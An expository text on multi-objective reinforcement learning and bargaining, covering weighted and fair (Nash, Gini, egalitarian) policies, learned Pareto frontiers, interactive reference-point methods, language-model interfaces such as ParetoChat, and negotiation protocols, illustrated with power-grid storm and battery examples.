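If the grid had a hundred batteries that could each be charged or flat, its model would have at least $2^{100}$ states, or about $10^{30}$, far too many to list. A simulator of the same grid can still run quickly, because it tracks only one state at a time. A reinforcement learning program tries out actions in a simulator, or uses records of past actions, and adjusts the policy to favour those that turned out well. The policy is usually a *neural network*, a function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. This lets the program apply what it learns in one state to similar states it has never visited.

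*Multi-objective reinforcement learning* does this for several parties. In a common version, the program keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$, which lists what each party will receive in total after action $a$ in state $s$. Whenever it sees the system move from $s$ to $s'$, it nudges the estimate towards

$$\rho(s,a) + \gamma\, Q(s',a'),$$

where $\rho(s,a)$ lists the parties' immediate utilities and $a'$ is the action that currently looks best in $s'$. "Best" can mean best for one fixed set of weights, best for whatever weights a user supplies, or best under a welfare function.

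### A policy for each set of weights

The program trains a policy on a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, then changes the weights and trains another. Each round approximately solves the weighted problem, and training is slow, so the choice of weights matters. One method, GPI-LS, keeps a priority list of the weights most worth training on next. Given new weights, it also reuses its earlier policies by comparing their value estimates in each state and taking the action with the highest weighted value. If the estimates are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good for those weights as any stored policy.

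Training gives only a point, whereas each exact solve in Forejt and colleagues' method also bounds what other policies can achieve. In the storm example, the exact solve with weights (4, 3) found $a_3$, which scores 3.5. Training might instead stop at a policy worth (0.45, 0.45), which scores 3.15. That policy is usable, but a line drawn through it would wrongly rule out $a_3$. If training got stuck on $a_1$, which scores 2.4, the program would find no improvement on the two points it already had and would miss $a_3$, the regions' best compromise.

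Weighted sums can also miss Pareto-optimal policies, however good the training. Suppose $a_3$ restored power to each region with a probability of only 0.3. It would still be Pareto-optimal among the three actions, and the only one to give both regions any chance of power. Yet no weights would select it, because $a_1$ or $a_2$ would always score higher. Its point lies below the straight line from (0.6, 0) to (0, 0.8), and weighted sums find only the convex part of a frontier, which excludes such points.

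If the parties accept lotteries, they lose nothing by this. Drawing $a_1$ with probability 4/7 and $a_2$ otherwise gives each region about 0.34, which is better than the action in the dent. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in finite models with a fixed number of steps, the value vectors of randomised policies form a polytope, so every Pareto-optimal policy maximises the weighted score for some set of positive weights. The theorem covers several decision-makers with several objectives each, and a single controller is the simplest case.

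The weights should be positive because a party with a weight of zero can lose out even when nobody else gains. If two controllers both give the north 0.6, and one gives the south 0.1 while the other gives it nothing, they score equally under the weights (1, 0). The dents do matter to parties who rule out randomness, or who judge a policy by what they actually receive. The robot taxi's policy of one ride in each neighbourhood was in one of these dents.

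### One network for all the weights

Training a separate network for each set of weights takes a lot of computation when there are many parties. A single network can instead take the weights as an input alongside the state. The Envelope algorithm draws weights at random during training and learns to choose good actions for each set. It can reuse one observed step for many sets of weights, because what happened and what each party received don't depend on the weights. After training, the parties can change the weights and get a new policy immediately.

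However, the network may perform much worse for some weights than for others. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, studied a popular way of learning more from each trial. After a trial, the program also trains the network as if the trade-off it achieved had been the one requested. For example, if a simulated one-legged robot is set to save energy, but shuffles forward briefly and falls over, the program treats the shuffle as a good answer to some other request. Over many trials, the network learns to produce only the few trade-offs that it happens to reach.

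This relabelling made results worse in 19 of 36 combinations of algorithm and task, and improved them in one. Bonin and colleagues count a set of weights as abandoned if the network delivers less than 90% of the weighted utility it delivers without relabelling. When they blended one part of the achieved trade-off with three parts of the requested one, the share of abandoned weight sets fell from 69% to 6%, and 16 of the 19 harmed cases recovered. They also found that the usual formula never gives weight to an objective whose values are always negative. If the north's utility were minus its number of outages, relabelled trials would always give the north no weight. The parties might not notice either problem, because the network still returns a policy whatever weights they enter.

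A network like this can also learn fair policies. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, replaced Envelope's weighted sum with the *generalised Gini welfare function*. It sorts the parties' utilities from lowest to highest, $u_{(1)} \le \dots \le u_{(k)}$, and computes

$$\sum_{i=1}^k w_i\,u_{(i)}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_k > 0,$$

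so the worst-off party always gets the largest weight, whoever it is. With weights (0.7, 0.3), the storm actions $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ score 0.18, 0.24 and 0.5. Like the egalitarian solution, it requires a common scale.

Siddique and colleagues argue that a policy with the highest Gini welfare is always optimal for some fixed weights. This is true if lotteries count as policies. In the spare generator example, sending the generator to either region scores 0.3, and tossing a coin to choose the region scores 0.5. Under equal weights, the coin toss is optimal but ties with the two pure policies, so a network that always picks a single best action would never return it.

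The experiments compared three new algorithms with GPI-LS, Envelope and a third existing method, running each with five random seeds. The first new algorithm is the basic version, the second also records what each party has already received, and the third keeps that record and adds random choices. The tasks were managing two endangered species that interact (sea otters and the abalone they eat), collecting three kinds of resources on a small grid, and choosing advertisements for seven products. The new algorithms had the highest Gini welfare in all three tasks, partly because the existing methods weren't designed to maximise it. Memory and randomness generally helped. The new algorithms work only when the controller has a finite list of actions.

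### Optimising the bargaining rule directly

Parties who have agreed on the Nash solution don't need policies for other weights. They can improve a single policy step by step in the direction that raises the sum of the logarithms of their gains. If $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, this direction is

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_i \log\big(u_i(\theta) - d_i\big) = \sum_i \frac{1}{u_i(\theta) - d_i}\,\nabla_\theta u_i(\theta).$$

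Here $\nabla_\theta u_i$, the *gradient* of party $i$'s value, is the direction of change in the parameters that raises that value fastest. So the program runs weighted training, but keeps resetting each party's weight to one divided by its current gain. In the battery example, a controller that never recharges gives the north a gain of 1 and the south a gain of 10, so the weights start at 1 and 0.1. One more discounted evening of recharging raises the north's gain by 0.9 and lowers the south's by 1, for a weighted change of $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. Because this is positive, the controller learns to recharge more often, until it reaches the Nash solution, where the weights are 0.2 and 0.18 and the weighted change is zero.

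The program has to estimate the gains from a limited number of runs, which biases the weights. If the north's gain is 5 but the estimates are 4 half the time and 6 the other half, the average weight is about 0.208 instead of 0.2, so the north counts for 4% too much.

FairDICE, which Kim and colleagues designed to learn from a fixed set of records without trying anything new, avoids putting noisy estimates inside the logarithm. It approximates the Nash program over occupancy measures, with an added penalty for straying from the data:

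$$\max_{y \ge 0}\ \sum_i \log u_i(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_{s,a} y^D_{s,a}\, f\!\left(\frac{y_{s,a}}{y^D_{s,a}}\right).$$

Here the entries of $y$ sum to one, $y^D_{s,a}$ is how often action $a$ in state $s$ appears in the records, and $f$ is a function such as $f(x) = \tfrac12(x-1)^2$, which is zero when the two frequencies match. The program includes the penalty because the records contain little evidence about actions that people rarely took. FairDICE solves the dual of this program, which has one multiplier per party and one value per state, and a neural network supplies the state values. The solution gives the ratio $y_{s,a}/y^D_{s,a}$ for each recorded action. A second network then learns to imitate the recorded actions, copying those with high ratios more closely. The penalty also removes ties, so a weighted solve with the right weights now selects the fair policy.

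But the penalty lets the data influence the bargain. In an example from Kim and colleagues, one action gives the two parties 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3 and 1. The Nash solution picks the first action with probability 0.583, giving the parties about 1.83 and 2.75. If the first action makes up 70% of the records and $\beta = 1$, the probability rises to 0.661 and the parties get about 1.68 and 2.98. The second party gains only because the action it prefers was more common in the records. The fallback, or disagreement point, can also come from the data. In their larger experiments, Kim and colleagues rescaled each reward so that its lowest recorded value was zero, which sets the fallback to receiving that value at every step. Parties with an agreed fallback would have to enter it themselves.

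Kim and colleagues first tested FairDICE on a small maze with three goals, one per party, using 300 recorded runs of a controller that moved at random. A policy that maximised the parties' total return reached a total of 0.086 by favouring the nearest goal. FairDICE reached 0.082 and divided it almost equally. It scored 0.996 on *Jain's index*, which is 1 when all parties get the same and 1/3 when one of three parties gets everything. The other policy scored 0.5. They also reported that FairDICE matched or beat methods that had searched through many sets of weights on simulated walking, hopping and swimming robots, and that it did well over a wide range of $\beta$.

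The robot results were wrong. Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] FairDICE*, found that a line of code multiplied every ratio by every action instead of pairing each ratio with its own action. All the recorded actions then counted equally, so the program imitated the data. This explains why $\beta$ made no difference. The FairDICE team confirmed the error. Nobody had noticed it because imitation produced good policies, probably because the data came from controllers that already balanced the goals fairly well.

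The maze results held up. On the robots, the corrected program was very sensitive to $\beta$ and did worse than plain imitation at most settings. At the best setting, it was about as good as imitation on most datasets and clearly better on one. Adema and colleagues also tried FairDICE on a model of a society of 100 people, each with their own objective. It came close to a fair policy when it learned from random decisions, but failed when the records came from an unfair policy. If a grid has always favoured the south, a new controller trained on its records might therefore learn to favour the south too.

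Choosing $\beta$ normally requires trial runs, but the method is meant for situations where trials are too dangerous. Parties who have a world model can run the trials in simulation. They should use separate runs to choose $\beta$ and to report the result, as Adema and colleagues did with their random seeds, because the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate true performance.

### When gradients bargain

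Companies train language models on several objectives at once, such as giving answers that are correct, short and clear. One method for this, Nash-MTL, uses the Nash formula in every training step. If $g_i$ is the gradient of objective $i$, it chooses the small change $\Delta$ to the parameters that solves

$$\max_{\Delta} \ \sum_i \log\,(g_i \cdot \Delta),$$

where $g_i \cdot \Delta$ is roughly how much objective $i$ improves. The fallback is to leave the parameters as they are.

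This is a bargain over the next step of training, and it generally doesn't lead to the parties' Nash solution. In the battery example, suppose training starts from the controller that never recharges, worth (1, 10). Recharging more would hurt the south, so no small change helps both regions, and the gradient bargain stops there. The parties' Nash solution would give the north five times as much. Each step's fallback is the current policy, so whoever chooses the starting point can largely decide the outcome. Parties who want the Nash solution need to use the formula with their own gains and disagreement point.

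The gradient version doesn't reliably protect every objective either. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) compared Nash-MTL with eight other existing methods and one of their own. They trained three small language models on mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. In 19 of the 30 runs, accuracy fell well below its peak while another objective improved. Eighteen of these runs were on two closely related models, and on both of them accuracy under Nash-MTL fell at least 10 percentage points from its peak. On the third model, this happened only with a fixed weighted sum. One of the affected models reached a final accuracy of 53.5% when trained for accuracy alone, but 35.9% when trained on a weighted sum of all three rewards.

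Lu and Jiang give a partial explanation. After a small training step of size $\eta$, the average change in objective $m$ is approximately

$$\eta \; \mathrm{Cov}(r_m,\, s),$$

where $r_m$ is an answer's reward on that objective, $s$ is its combined score, and the covariance is over the answers that the model currently gives. Suppose a model gives two kinds of answer. One is correct but long, with rewards of 1, 0.2 and 0.5 for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The other is short, clear and wrong, with rewards of 0, 1 and 1. The wrong answer has the higher total, so training makes it more common and accuracy falls.

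The formula describes only one step at a time, and Lu and Jiang found that it didn't explain the late fall in accuracy on the mathematics problems, where the covariance was almost never negative. Their method, which raises an objective's weight when its covariance drops below a target, still helped. With the highest target they tried, one model's final accuracy rose from 35.8% to 43.5%, though its answers became somewhat less concise. When the objectives are the parties' values, the total can keep rising while one party loses. The parties should track each party's value throughout training and keep earlier versions of the policy in case a later one is worse for someone.

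### How good is a learned frontier?

Researchers often score a set of learned policies by its *hypervolume*. They choose a reference point that is worse for every party than any policy in the set, and measure the volume of all outcomes that are better than this point but no better than at least one of the policies. With two parties, this is the total area covered by overlapping rectangles that share a corner at the reference point.

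The choice of reference point can change which set of policies ranks higher. In the storm example, suppose one program finds only $a_3$, worth (0.5, 0.5), and another finds two policies worth (0.54, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.62).

| Reference point | Only $a_3$ | The two other policies |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.25 | 0.258 |
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.09 | 0.066 |
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.04 | 0 |

The pair wins if the regions are measured from zero, but scores nothing if they are measured from a guaranteed minimum of 0.3. The effect may be smaller in real experiments. On a task with five objectives in *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the same method won with both reference points, but its score was 8 times the runner-up's with one and about 4 times with the other. Some papers use more than one reference point. *APEX* (2026), a paper on training image generators,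 measures its main results from the original model's performance and its other results from performance early in training.

Random variation can also make rankings unreliable. The version of Siddique and colleagues' algorithm with memory and randomness had the highest average hypervolume in all three tasks, but on the advertising task its score of $10.62 \pm 2.45$ was not really different from Envelope's $10.55 \pm 1.96$.

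An alternative is to draw weights at random and average the weighted utility that the policies deliver. Bonin and colleagues point out that this needs no reference point. However, someone must decide how likely each set of weights is, and the parties could dispute that as easily as a reference point.

Neither score measures how much better the policies could be. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) defines a policy's *hypervolume contribution* as the increase in hypervolume when that policy is added to a set. Measured from zero, adding $a_3$ to the pair above raises the hypervolume from 0.258 to 0.298, still below the true frontier's 0.35, which includes lotteries. In a model too large to solve, the true frontier's hypervolume is unknown, and learning alone gives no upper bound on how much the program missed.

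The values of the policies are also only estimates. If a policy restores the north's power in 500 out of 1,000 simulated storms, its true probability of doing so is likely between about 0.47 and 0.53. Estimating the risk of a rare disaster can take far more runs. To be 95% confident that the risk of collapse is below 1%, the parties need about 300 independent runs without a collapse. To be as confident that it is below one in a million, they need about 3 million.

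Defenders of learning can reply that it doesn't matter how a program found a policy if someone can verify it afterwards. Checking a policy is easier than searching for one because the controller has no choices left once the policy is fixed. Each party's value then comes from a system of linear equations with one unknown for every state the policy can reach. Forejt and colleagues did this calculation as part of their weighted solves, even on their model with nearly 2.5 million states. A learned policy that picks its actions from the current state could be checked the same way on a model of that size.

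But exact methods can already solve models of that size. Verification would be most valuable for larger models, and might be possible there if the learned policy reaches only a small fraction of the states. The evidence here doesn't show that verification works at that scale. Kim and colleagues, Siddique and colleagues, and Lu and Jiang all report averages from test runs and no formal proofs, and neural networks make proofs harder. Even a successful proof would cover only the policy the program found, so it couldn't rule out a better one.

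## How can people steer through the trade-offs?

Most people can't say what weight each region's power supply should have, but they can look at a policy and say what they would change. *Interactive methods* rely on this. The program shows a Pareto-optimal policy, the person asks for a change, and the program solves the problem again. This repeats until the person accepts a policy or gives up.

Adjusting weights is a poor way to ask for changes. In the battery example, raising the north's share of the total weight from 52% to 53% switches the best controller from never recharging to always recharging, skipping every policy in between. *Solving multi-objective optimization problems in conservation with the reference point method* (2016) also criticises weighted sums for favouring extreme solutions, and recommends asking people for target values instead.

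### Wishing for an outcome

In the *reference point method*, a person names a value $r_i$ that they would like each party to get. Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, sums up nearly two decades of work on it. The solver maximises an *achievement function*, which in its simplest form is

$$\min_i\,(u_i - r_i) \;+\; \varepsilon \sum_i (u_i - r_i),$$

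where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The first term is the difference between value and wish for the party that does worst by this measure.

Suppose someone in the storm example wants (0.55, 0.60). No policy achieves this, because $3 \times 0.55 + 5 \times 0.60 = 4.65$, which is over the limit of 4. Lowering both values by $t$ reduces the sum by $8t$, so the sum reaches the limit at $t \approx 0.081$. The solver returns about (0.469, 0.519), using a lottery that picks $a_3$ with probability 15/16 and $a_2$ otherwise.

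The same formula works when the wish is too modest. If the person asks for (0.3, 0.4), the solver raises both values by about 0.138 and returns (0.438, 0.538). An older method, *goal programming*, minimises the distance to the wish, so it would stop at (0.3, 0.4) and leave both regions worse off than necessary. The economist Herbert Simon argued that people often stop looking once they reach their targets. Wierzbicki wants the program to behave like a perfect staff, which keeps working when the boss's target is easy. The person therefore doesn't need to know in advance what is possible, and learns from each answer how far the wish was from the frontier.

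The small sum breaks ties. In the earlier example with three regions, controller C gave gains of (0.5, 0.5, 1), while an equal lottery over A and B gave (0.5, 0.5, 1.5). If the wish is zero for everyone, the first term is 0.5 for both options, and the solver chooses the lottery because its sum is larger.

The size of $\varepsilon$ also limits how lopsided a trade-off the solver will accept. Suppose a change costs one party $\delta$, gives another $G$ and harms nobody else. The first term falls by at most $\delta$ and the sum rises by at least $G - \delta$. If the current outcome is the best, the change can't improve the function, so

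$$G \le \Big(1 + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big)\,\delta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the solver always makes a change that would give one party more than 101 times what it takes from another. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the limit is about 4.3. At that setting, the solver never stops partway along the steep edge of the storm frontier, even if someone wishes for a point there, because the south gains 5 for every 1 the north loses.

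For an MDP, the solver can use the egalitarian linear program, replacing the disagreement point with the wish and adding the small sum to the objective. Perny and Weng's compromise solutions for MDPs are of this kind. If someone in the battery example wishes for (4, 8), the program returns about (3.37, 7.37), and the controller recharges a flat battery about 40% of the time.

Parties who rule out lotteries can also use the method, since Wierzbicki shows that it can reach efficient outcomes even where the frontier dents inward. In the earlier variant where $a_3$ gave each region only 0.3, the parties would find $a_3$ by wishing for (0.3, 0.3), though the search over pure policies may be slow.

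### Bargaining solutions as wishes

Two of the bargaining solutions correspond to particular wishes. Divide each party's difference by a scale $s_i$, so that the first term becomes

$$\min_i \frac{u_i - r_i}{s_i}.$$

If the wish is the disagreement point and every scale is 1, this is the egalitarian formula. If each scale is instead the party's largest possible gain, $m_i - d_i$, it is the Kalai–Smorodinsky formula. The small sum again breaks ties. With three or more parties, it may break them differently from the lexicographic refinement, because it favours the largest total rather than the next-worst-off party. There is no similar shortcut to the Nash solution, since someone would have to compute it before a person could wish for it directly.

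Wierzbicki suggests opening a session with a "neutral compromise", which sets each party's wish at the middle of its range and scales by the range's width. If the ranges run from $d_i$ to $m_i$, this is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution again, because moving the wish to the middle lowers every party's score by the same amount, one half. In the storm example, the session would open at about (0.41, 0.55).

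But analysts usually start each party's range at the worst value that party gets anywhere on the frontier. If the regions would fall back on their existing arrangement, worth (0.2, 0.4), the neutral compromise stays at (0.41, 0.55), while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to about (0.39, 0.57). The opening policy is then neutral only in that it ignores what the regions already have.

### Saying what should change

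Some people find it easier to react to a policy than to name target values. In NIMBUS, a method developed by Miettinen and Mäkelä, a person looks at the current outcome and puts each objective into one of five classes:

- it should improve
- it should improve up to a stated level
- it is acceptable as it is
- it may get worse, down to a stated limit
- it may change freely.

Because the current outcome is already efficient, at least one objective must improve and at least one must be allowed to get worse. The program turns the classes into an optimisation problem and returns up to four new outcomes, each from a slightly different formula.

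Suppose the current choice for the three regions is the equal lottery over controllers A and B. Someone asks for the north to improve, lets the south fall to 0.4, and calls the east acceptable. Raising the probability of B to 60% gives (0.6, 0.4, 1.6), which improves the north and also the east.

*Preference Guided Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation for Accessible Route Planning* (2026) describes a route planner for people with accessibility needs that requires even less input from the user, who only names the objective that should improve. The program picks a lower bound that guarantees the improvement and searches for a Pareto-optimal route that exceeds it. It also records which combinations of values it has found impossible and which it hasn't explored yet.

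*Interactive Decision Maps*, a technique from a 2004 book by Lotov, Bushenkov and Kamenev, shows the trade-offs as a picture. The program first approximates the whole achievable set. It then plots two parties' values on the axes and draws a contour for each level of a third party's value, like the height lines on a hiking map. The contours never cross, because requiring more for the third party can only shrink what is left for the other two. Sliders set the values for the fourth and fifth parties.

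For the three regions, the map would show the north's gain on one axis and the south's on the other. If the east needs only 1, the other two can share one unit however they like. The south can have at most 0.5 if the east asks for 1.5, and at most 0.2 if the east asks for 1.8. Everyone can see these limits before making a demand. The technique works for three to about eight objectives, but someone has to compute the map first. The reference point method requires solving only the problems that people ask about.

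### When each party makes its own wish

In the method described so far, one person states the wish for everyone. Wierzbicki considered groups in *The Use of Reference Objective Levels in Group Assessment of Solutions* (1979). In the obvious group version, each party names the value it wants for itself, and the solver uses the combined list as the wish.

This rewards exaggeration. If the north asks for 0.65 instead of 0.55 while the south still asks for 0.60, the outcome moves from (0.469, 0.519) to about (0.508, 0.458). If the south then raises its own wish to 0.70, the outcome returns to (0.469, 0.519), because both wishes have risen by 0.1. Both wishes are now a less accurate guide to what the regions need.

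Suppose the rules let each region ask for at most its best possible value, and every region asks for that much. If the solver measures each shortfall as a fraction of the region's largest possible gain, the result is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which the regions could have applied at the start. The method seems more useful within each region. For example, the north's representatives could use it to work out what they would accept in return for a smaller share.

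### How people behave in these sessions

An interactive method works well if people eventually reach an outcome they would still prefer after seeing the alternatives, but the evidence that they do is weak. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) summarises a 1997 review by Korhonen and Wallenius of their own experiments and practical experience. People went back to options they had rejected, made mistakes, and discovered preferences they didn't have at the start. Sessions often ended after only a few rounds, perhaps because people were satisfied, but they might also have been tired, or have minded each loss more than they valued the matching gain.

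The last explanation is especially relevant on a Pareto frontier, where every step makes at least one objective worse. The NAUTILUS methods avoid this problem by starting from a poor outcome and improving every objective at each step, so people choose between different gains until they reach the frontier.

The starting point can also influence the result. *The effects of anchoring in interactive multiple criteria decision making solution methods* (1997) describes an experiment on a problem with three objectives. Participants stayed close to the starting point when they used the Zionts–Wallenius method, which estimates weights from people's judgments about trade-offs. When they could search freely, the effect wasn't statistically significant. This suggests that the structure of the method matters, although the effect may still have been present in the free search.

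A larger experiment, with 320 people, found a similar bias in a related task. In *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, an analyst asked people for the midpoint in value between two outcomes, and the analyst's starting suggestion affected the results. People have to make similar judgements in an interactive optimisation session, though the experiment didn't include one.

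In a bargain, whoever chooses the first policy shown may therefore have some influence over the final one. The parties could run several sessions from different starting points, perhaps one from each party's favourite policy, and check whether they end at similar policies. If they don't, the final choice partly reflects the order in which people saw the options.

Researchers are still working out how to compare these methods. A pilot study of NIMBUS and the reference point method had too few participants for statistically significant results. Afsar, Silvennoinen and colleagues (2024), in *An experimental design for comparing interactive methods based on their desirable properties*, then designed a longer questionnaire and gave each participant only one method to avoid tiring them. The questions separate satisfaction with the process from confidence in the final solution, since a person can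 like the outcome but not want to use the method again. Other studies are small, such as *Introducing Interactions in Multi-Objective Optimization of Software Architectures* (2023), which had 14 participants, mostly academics. People who represent a region and have to defend the outcome at home may behave differently from volunteers with nothing at stake.

### Language models as interpreters and stand-ins

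Language models can let people make requests in ordinary words. Ceyhan, of the food delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, built ParetoChat to do this. A user might ask for something "in between" two earlier solutions, and the language model translates the request into weights, a reference point, an order of priorities or limits on the objectives. A conventional solver then finds the solution, and the program shows the user how it interpreted the request.

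Ceyhan tested it without human participants, using a second language model agent as the decision-maker. A hidden formula scored each solution the agent saw, so the agent had to discover its own preferences along the way. One set of tests used knapsack problems, where the task is to pick items that score well on several objectives without exceeding a weight limit. The table gives averages over 30 runs with three objectives. The loss is the distance between the final solution's score and the best possible score, as a percentage of the gap between the best and worst efficient solutions.

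| Method | Solutions seen, linear score | Loss | Solutions seen, curved score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIMBUS | 17.8 | 6.4% | 20.9 | 1.5% |
| Reference point method | 18.1 | 1.6% | 25.0 | 0.7% |
| ParetoChat | 6.1 | 4.2% | 6.6 | 3.3% |

ParetoChat needed about a third as many solutions, but with the curved score it had the largest loss on all four types of problem. When Ceyhan told the simulated decision-maker to keep going for at least 15 rounds, the loss with the linear score fell from 4.2% to 1.7%, and the number of runs that found the best solution rose from 1 to 9. Ceyhan doubts that people would put up with so many rounds.

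The simulation can't show whether people would get tired, anchor on the first solution or change their minds. Gemini 2.5 Pro played both the decision-maker and the interpreter, so they may have been unusually good at interpreting each other.

In a trial on real delivery data, ParetoChat showed a different weakness: it didn't put an objective strictly first until the user named the technical method for doing so. The user asked for the lowest possible delivery delay, and ParetoChat gave that objective 80% of the weight, for a total delay of 288 minutes. The user repeated the request and got the same solution. A third attempt raised the weight to 90% and reached 285 minutes. When the user asked for lexicographic optimisation by name, the delay stayed at 285 minutes and another objective got worse, because the company's solver doesn't guarantee optimal answers.

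Other systems rely more on language models. *LAPPI* (2025) uses conversation to set up the optimisation problem itself, including the score for each option, so a misunderstanding at that stage would affect every later answer. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025) has a language model choose from a large set of options for a person, based on a written description of what they want. A party could use this method to narrow down thousands of policies, but the model's choices are only guesses about what the party would accept.

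Translation errors matter more with several parties, because misreading one party's request changes what the others get. ParetoChat has no mechanism for group decisions. Suppose the south asks for a probability of at least 0.55, and the program instead gives the south 20% more weight than the north. The solver would still choose $a_3$, which gives the south only 0.5. Anyone who asks for a guarantee through such an interface can catch this kind of error by checking that the solver received the request as a constraint.

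## Should the outcome be computed centrally or negotiated?

Most of the methods so far assume that the parties give their utilities and fallbacks to one program. The program then computes an efficient outcome under the agreed rule, usually in polynomial time if the parties accept lotteries. The parties could instead negotiate by making and answering offers. Each could then keep its utilities private and refuse any offer it disliked, but they might reach no deal, or settle on one when another would have been better for everyone.

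Critch gives a reason to keep the process simple. If two countries find it too hard to bargain over a shared AI system, each may build its own, and the two systems may end up competing. A solver makes bargaining much shorter, but it depends on honest inputs. *Efficient Network Sharing with Asymmetric Constraint Information* (2019) describes a company that owns a network link and alone knows its capacity. If the company understates the capacity, the price and its profit rise, but the network as a whole is worse off.

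### Taking turns to make offers

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) presents the best-known model of negotiation, in which two players divide a pie. One proposes a division, and the other accepts it or makes a counter-offer. They take turns this way, with no limit on the number of rounds, until one accepts. The players want to settle because delay leaves them worse off. In a later version, they don't mind waiting, but after each refusal the talks break down for good with probability $p$.

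Suppose the north and south negotiate this way over the storm example, and a breakdown leaves both with nothing. The north should offer the south exactly what the south would expect to get by refusing, since a lower offer would fail and a higher one would be a waste. The same goes for the south. If the north always proposes $u = (u_1, u_2)$ and the south always proposes $v = (v_1, v_2)$, both on the frontier, then

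$$u_2 = (1-p)\,v_2 \quad\text{and}\quad v_1 = (1-p)\,u_1.$$

| Chance of breakdown after a refusal | Outcome if the north starts | Outcome if the south starts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | (0.536, 0.320) | (0.268, 0.639) |
| 10% | (0.505, 0.475) | (0.455, 0.527) |
| 1% | (0.500, 0.498) | (0.495, 0.503) |

Whoever starts has an advantage, but it shrinks as $p$ falls, and both outcomes approach the Nash solution, (0.5, 0.5). This is because the two equations together give $u_1u_2 = (1-p)\,u_1v_2 = v_1v_2$, so the two proposals always have the same Nash product. They are on opposite sides of the point where the product is largest, and they approach it as $p$ falls. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) proved that this happens whether the players fear a breakdown or are impatient. In Garrido-Merchán's example with impatient players, the first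 proposer gets two thirds of a pie when each refusal halves its value, but only 50.25% when each refusal reduces its value by 1%.

In theory, the negotiation takes one round, because the first proposer works out what the other party will accept and offers it. The proposer can do this only if it knows the other party's utilities, but negotiation was supposed to let the parties keep those private. When preferences are private, even rational parties may fail to agree.

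The negotiated outcome also depends on how much each party loses by waiting. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) explain in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that when players lose only through delay and offers follow one another quickly, each player's bargaining power is inversely proportional to its discount rate. If the south discounts delay at half the north's rate, the regions end up at about (0.44, 0.53) instead of (0.5, 0.5). If each player instead loses a fixed amount per round, and the first proposer loses less, the first proposer gets everything in Rubinstein's model. Parties who don't think patience should affect the outcome can use a solver instead.

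The model also gives parties at least one principled way to argue about the disagreement point. Suppose the regions can return to their existing arrangement, worth (0.2, 0.4), whenever they like. A solver that uses this arrangement as the disagreement point returns about (0.43, 0.54). But in Binmore and colleagues' model, an option to walk away makes no difference unless it is worth more to a party than the deal it would otherwise get. Both regions would otherwise get 0.5, so the south's threat to leave isn't credible and the outcome stays at (0.5, 0.5). The existing arrangement belongs in the Nash formula if the talks could accidentally break down and leave the regions with it, but not if they would return to it only by choice.

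The prediction fails with three players. Binmore and colleagues describe an example by Avner Shaked in which players take turns proposing how to divide a pie, and a proposal passes only if everyone accepts it. If each refusal reduces the pie's value by no more than half, rational play can produce any division. The same can happen with two very patient players if they can divide a dollar only into whole cents. Regions choosing from a short list of policies without lotteries could have the same problem.

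### Conceding step by step

People often negotiate by starting with the deal they like best and conceding gradually. Endriss (2006), in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, studies a formal version of this. In each round, two parties simultaneously propose deals from a finite list. After the first round, each may repeat its proposal or switch to one that is better for the other party. They reach agreement when one party likes the other's proposal at least as much as its own. If neither concedes in a round, the talks fail.

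The economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed a rule in 1930 for who should concede. If a party's fallback is worth zero, its willingness to risk failure is

$$Z_i = \frac{u_i(\text{own proposal}) - u_i(\text{other's proposal})}{u_i(\text{own proposal})}.$$

This is the share of its own proposal's value that a party would lose by accepting the other party's proposal. The party with the lower share concedes, by enough that the other must concede next. If the shares are equal, both concede. In the storm example, suppose the list contains the three actions, an equal lottery over $a_1$ and $a_3$, and an equal lottery over $a_2$ and $a_3$.

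| Round | North proposes | South proposes | $Z$ for the north | $Z$ for the south | Next to concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0) | (0, 0.8) | 1 | 1 | both |
| 2 | (0.55, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.65) | 0.55 | 0.62 | north |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.65) | 0.50 | 0.23 | south |
| 4 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | | | agreed |

The region with the lower $Z$ is always the one whose proposal has the lower product of utilities, so if both regions follow the rule, they end at the deal on the list with the largest product, which is the Nash solution. Negotiating over a list of $m$ deals takes at most about $2m$ rounds, since neither region can concede more than $m-1$ times.

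Each region can tell from its own utilities whether the other has really conceded. But to apply Zeuthen's rule, it also has to know the other's $Z$, which the other has a reason to exaggerate. The rule also isn't quite stable, because if both regions have the same $Z$ just before agreement, one can gain by standing still while the other concedes. *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) notes that schemes like Zeuthen's need an outside arbiter to make the players take the required steps.

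An arbiter who knows the parties' utilities can use a much simpler procedure, in which each party submits one deal and the arbiter picks the one with the largest product of utilities. Endriss notes that this takes one step, works for any number of parties and gives none of them a reason to deviate. However, it is still a central computation, with the parties searching for candidate deals.

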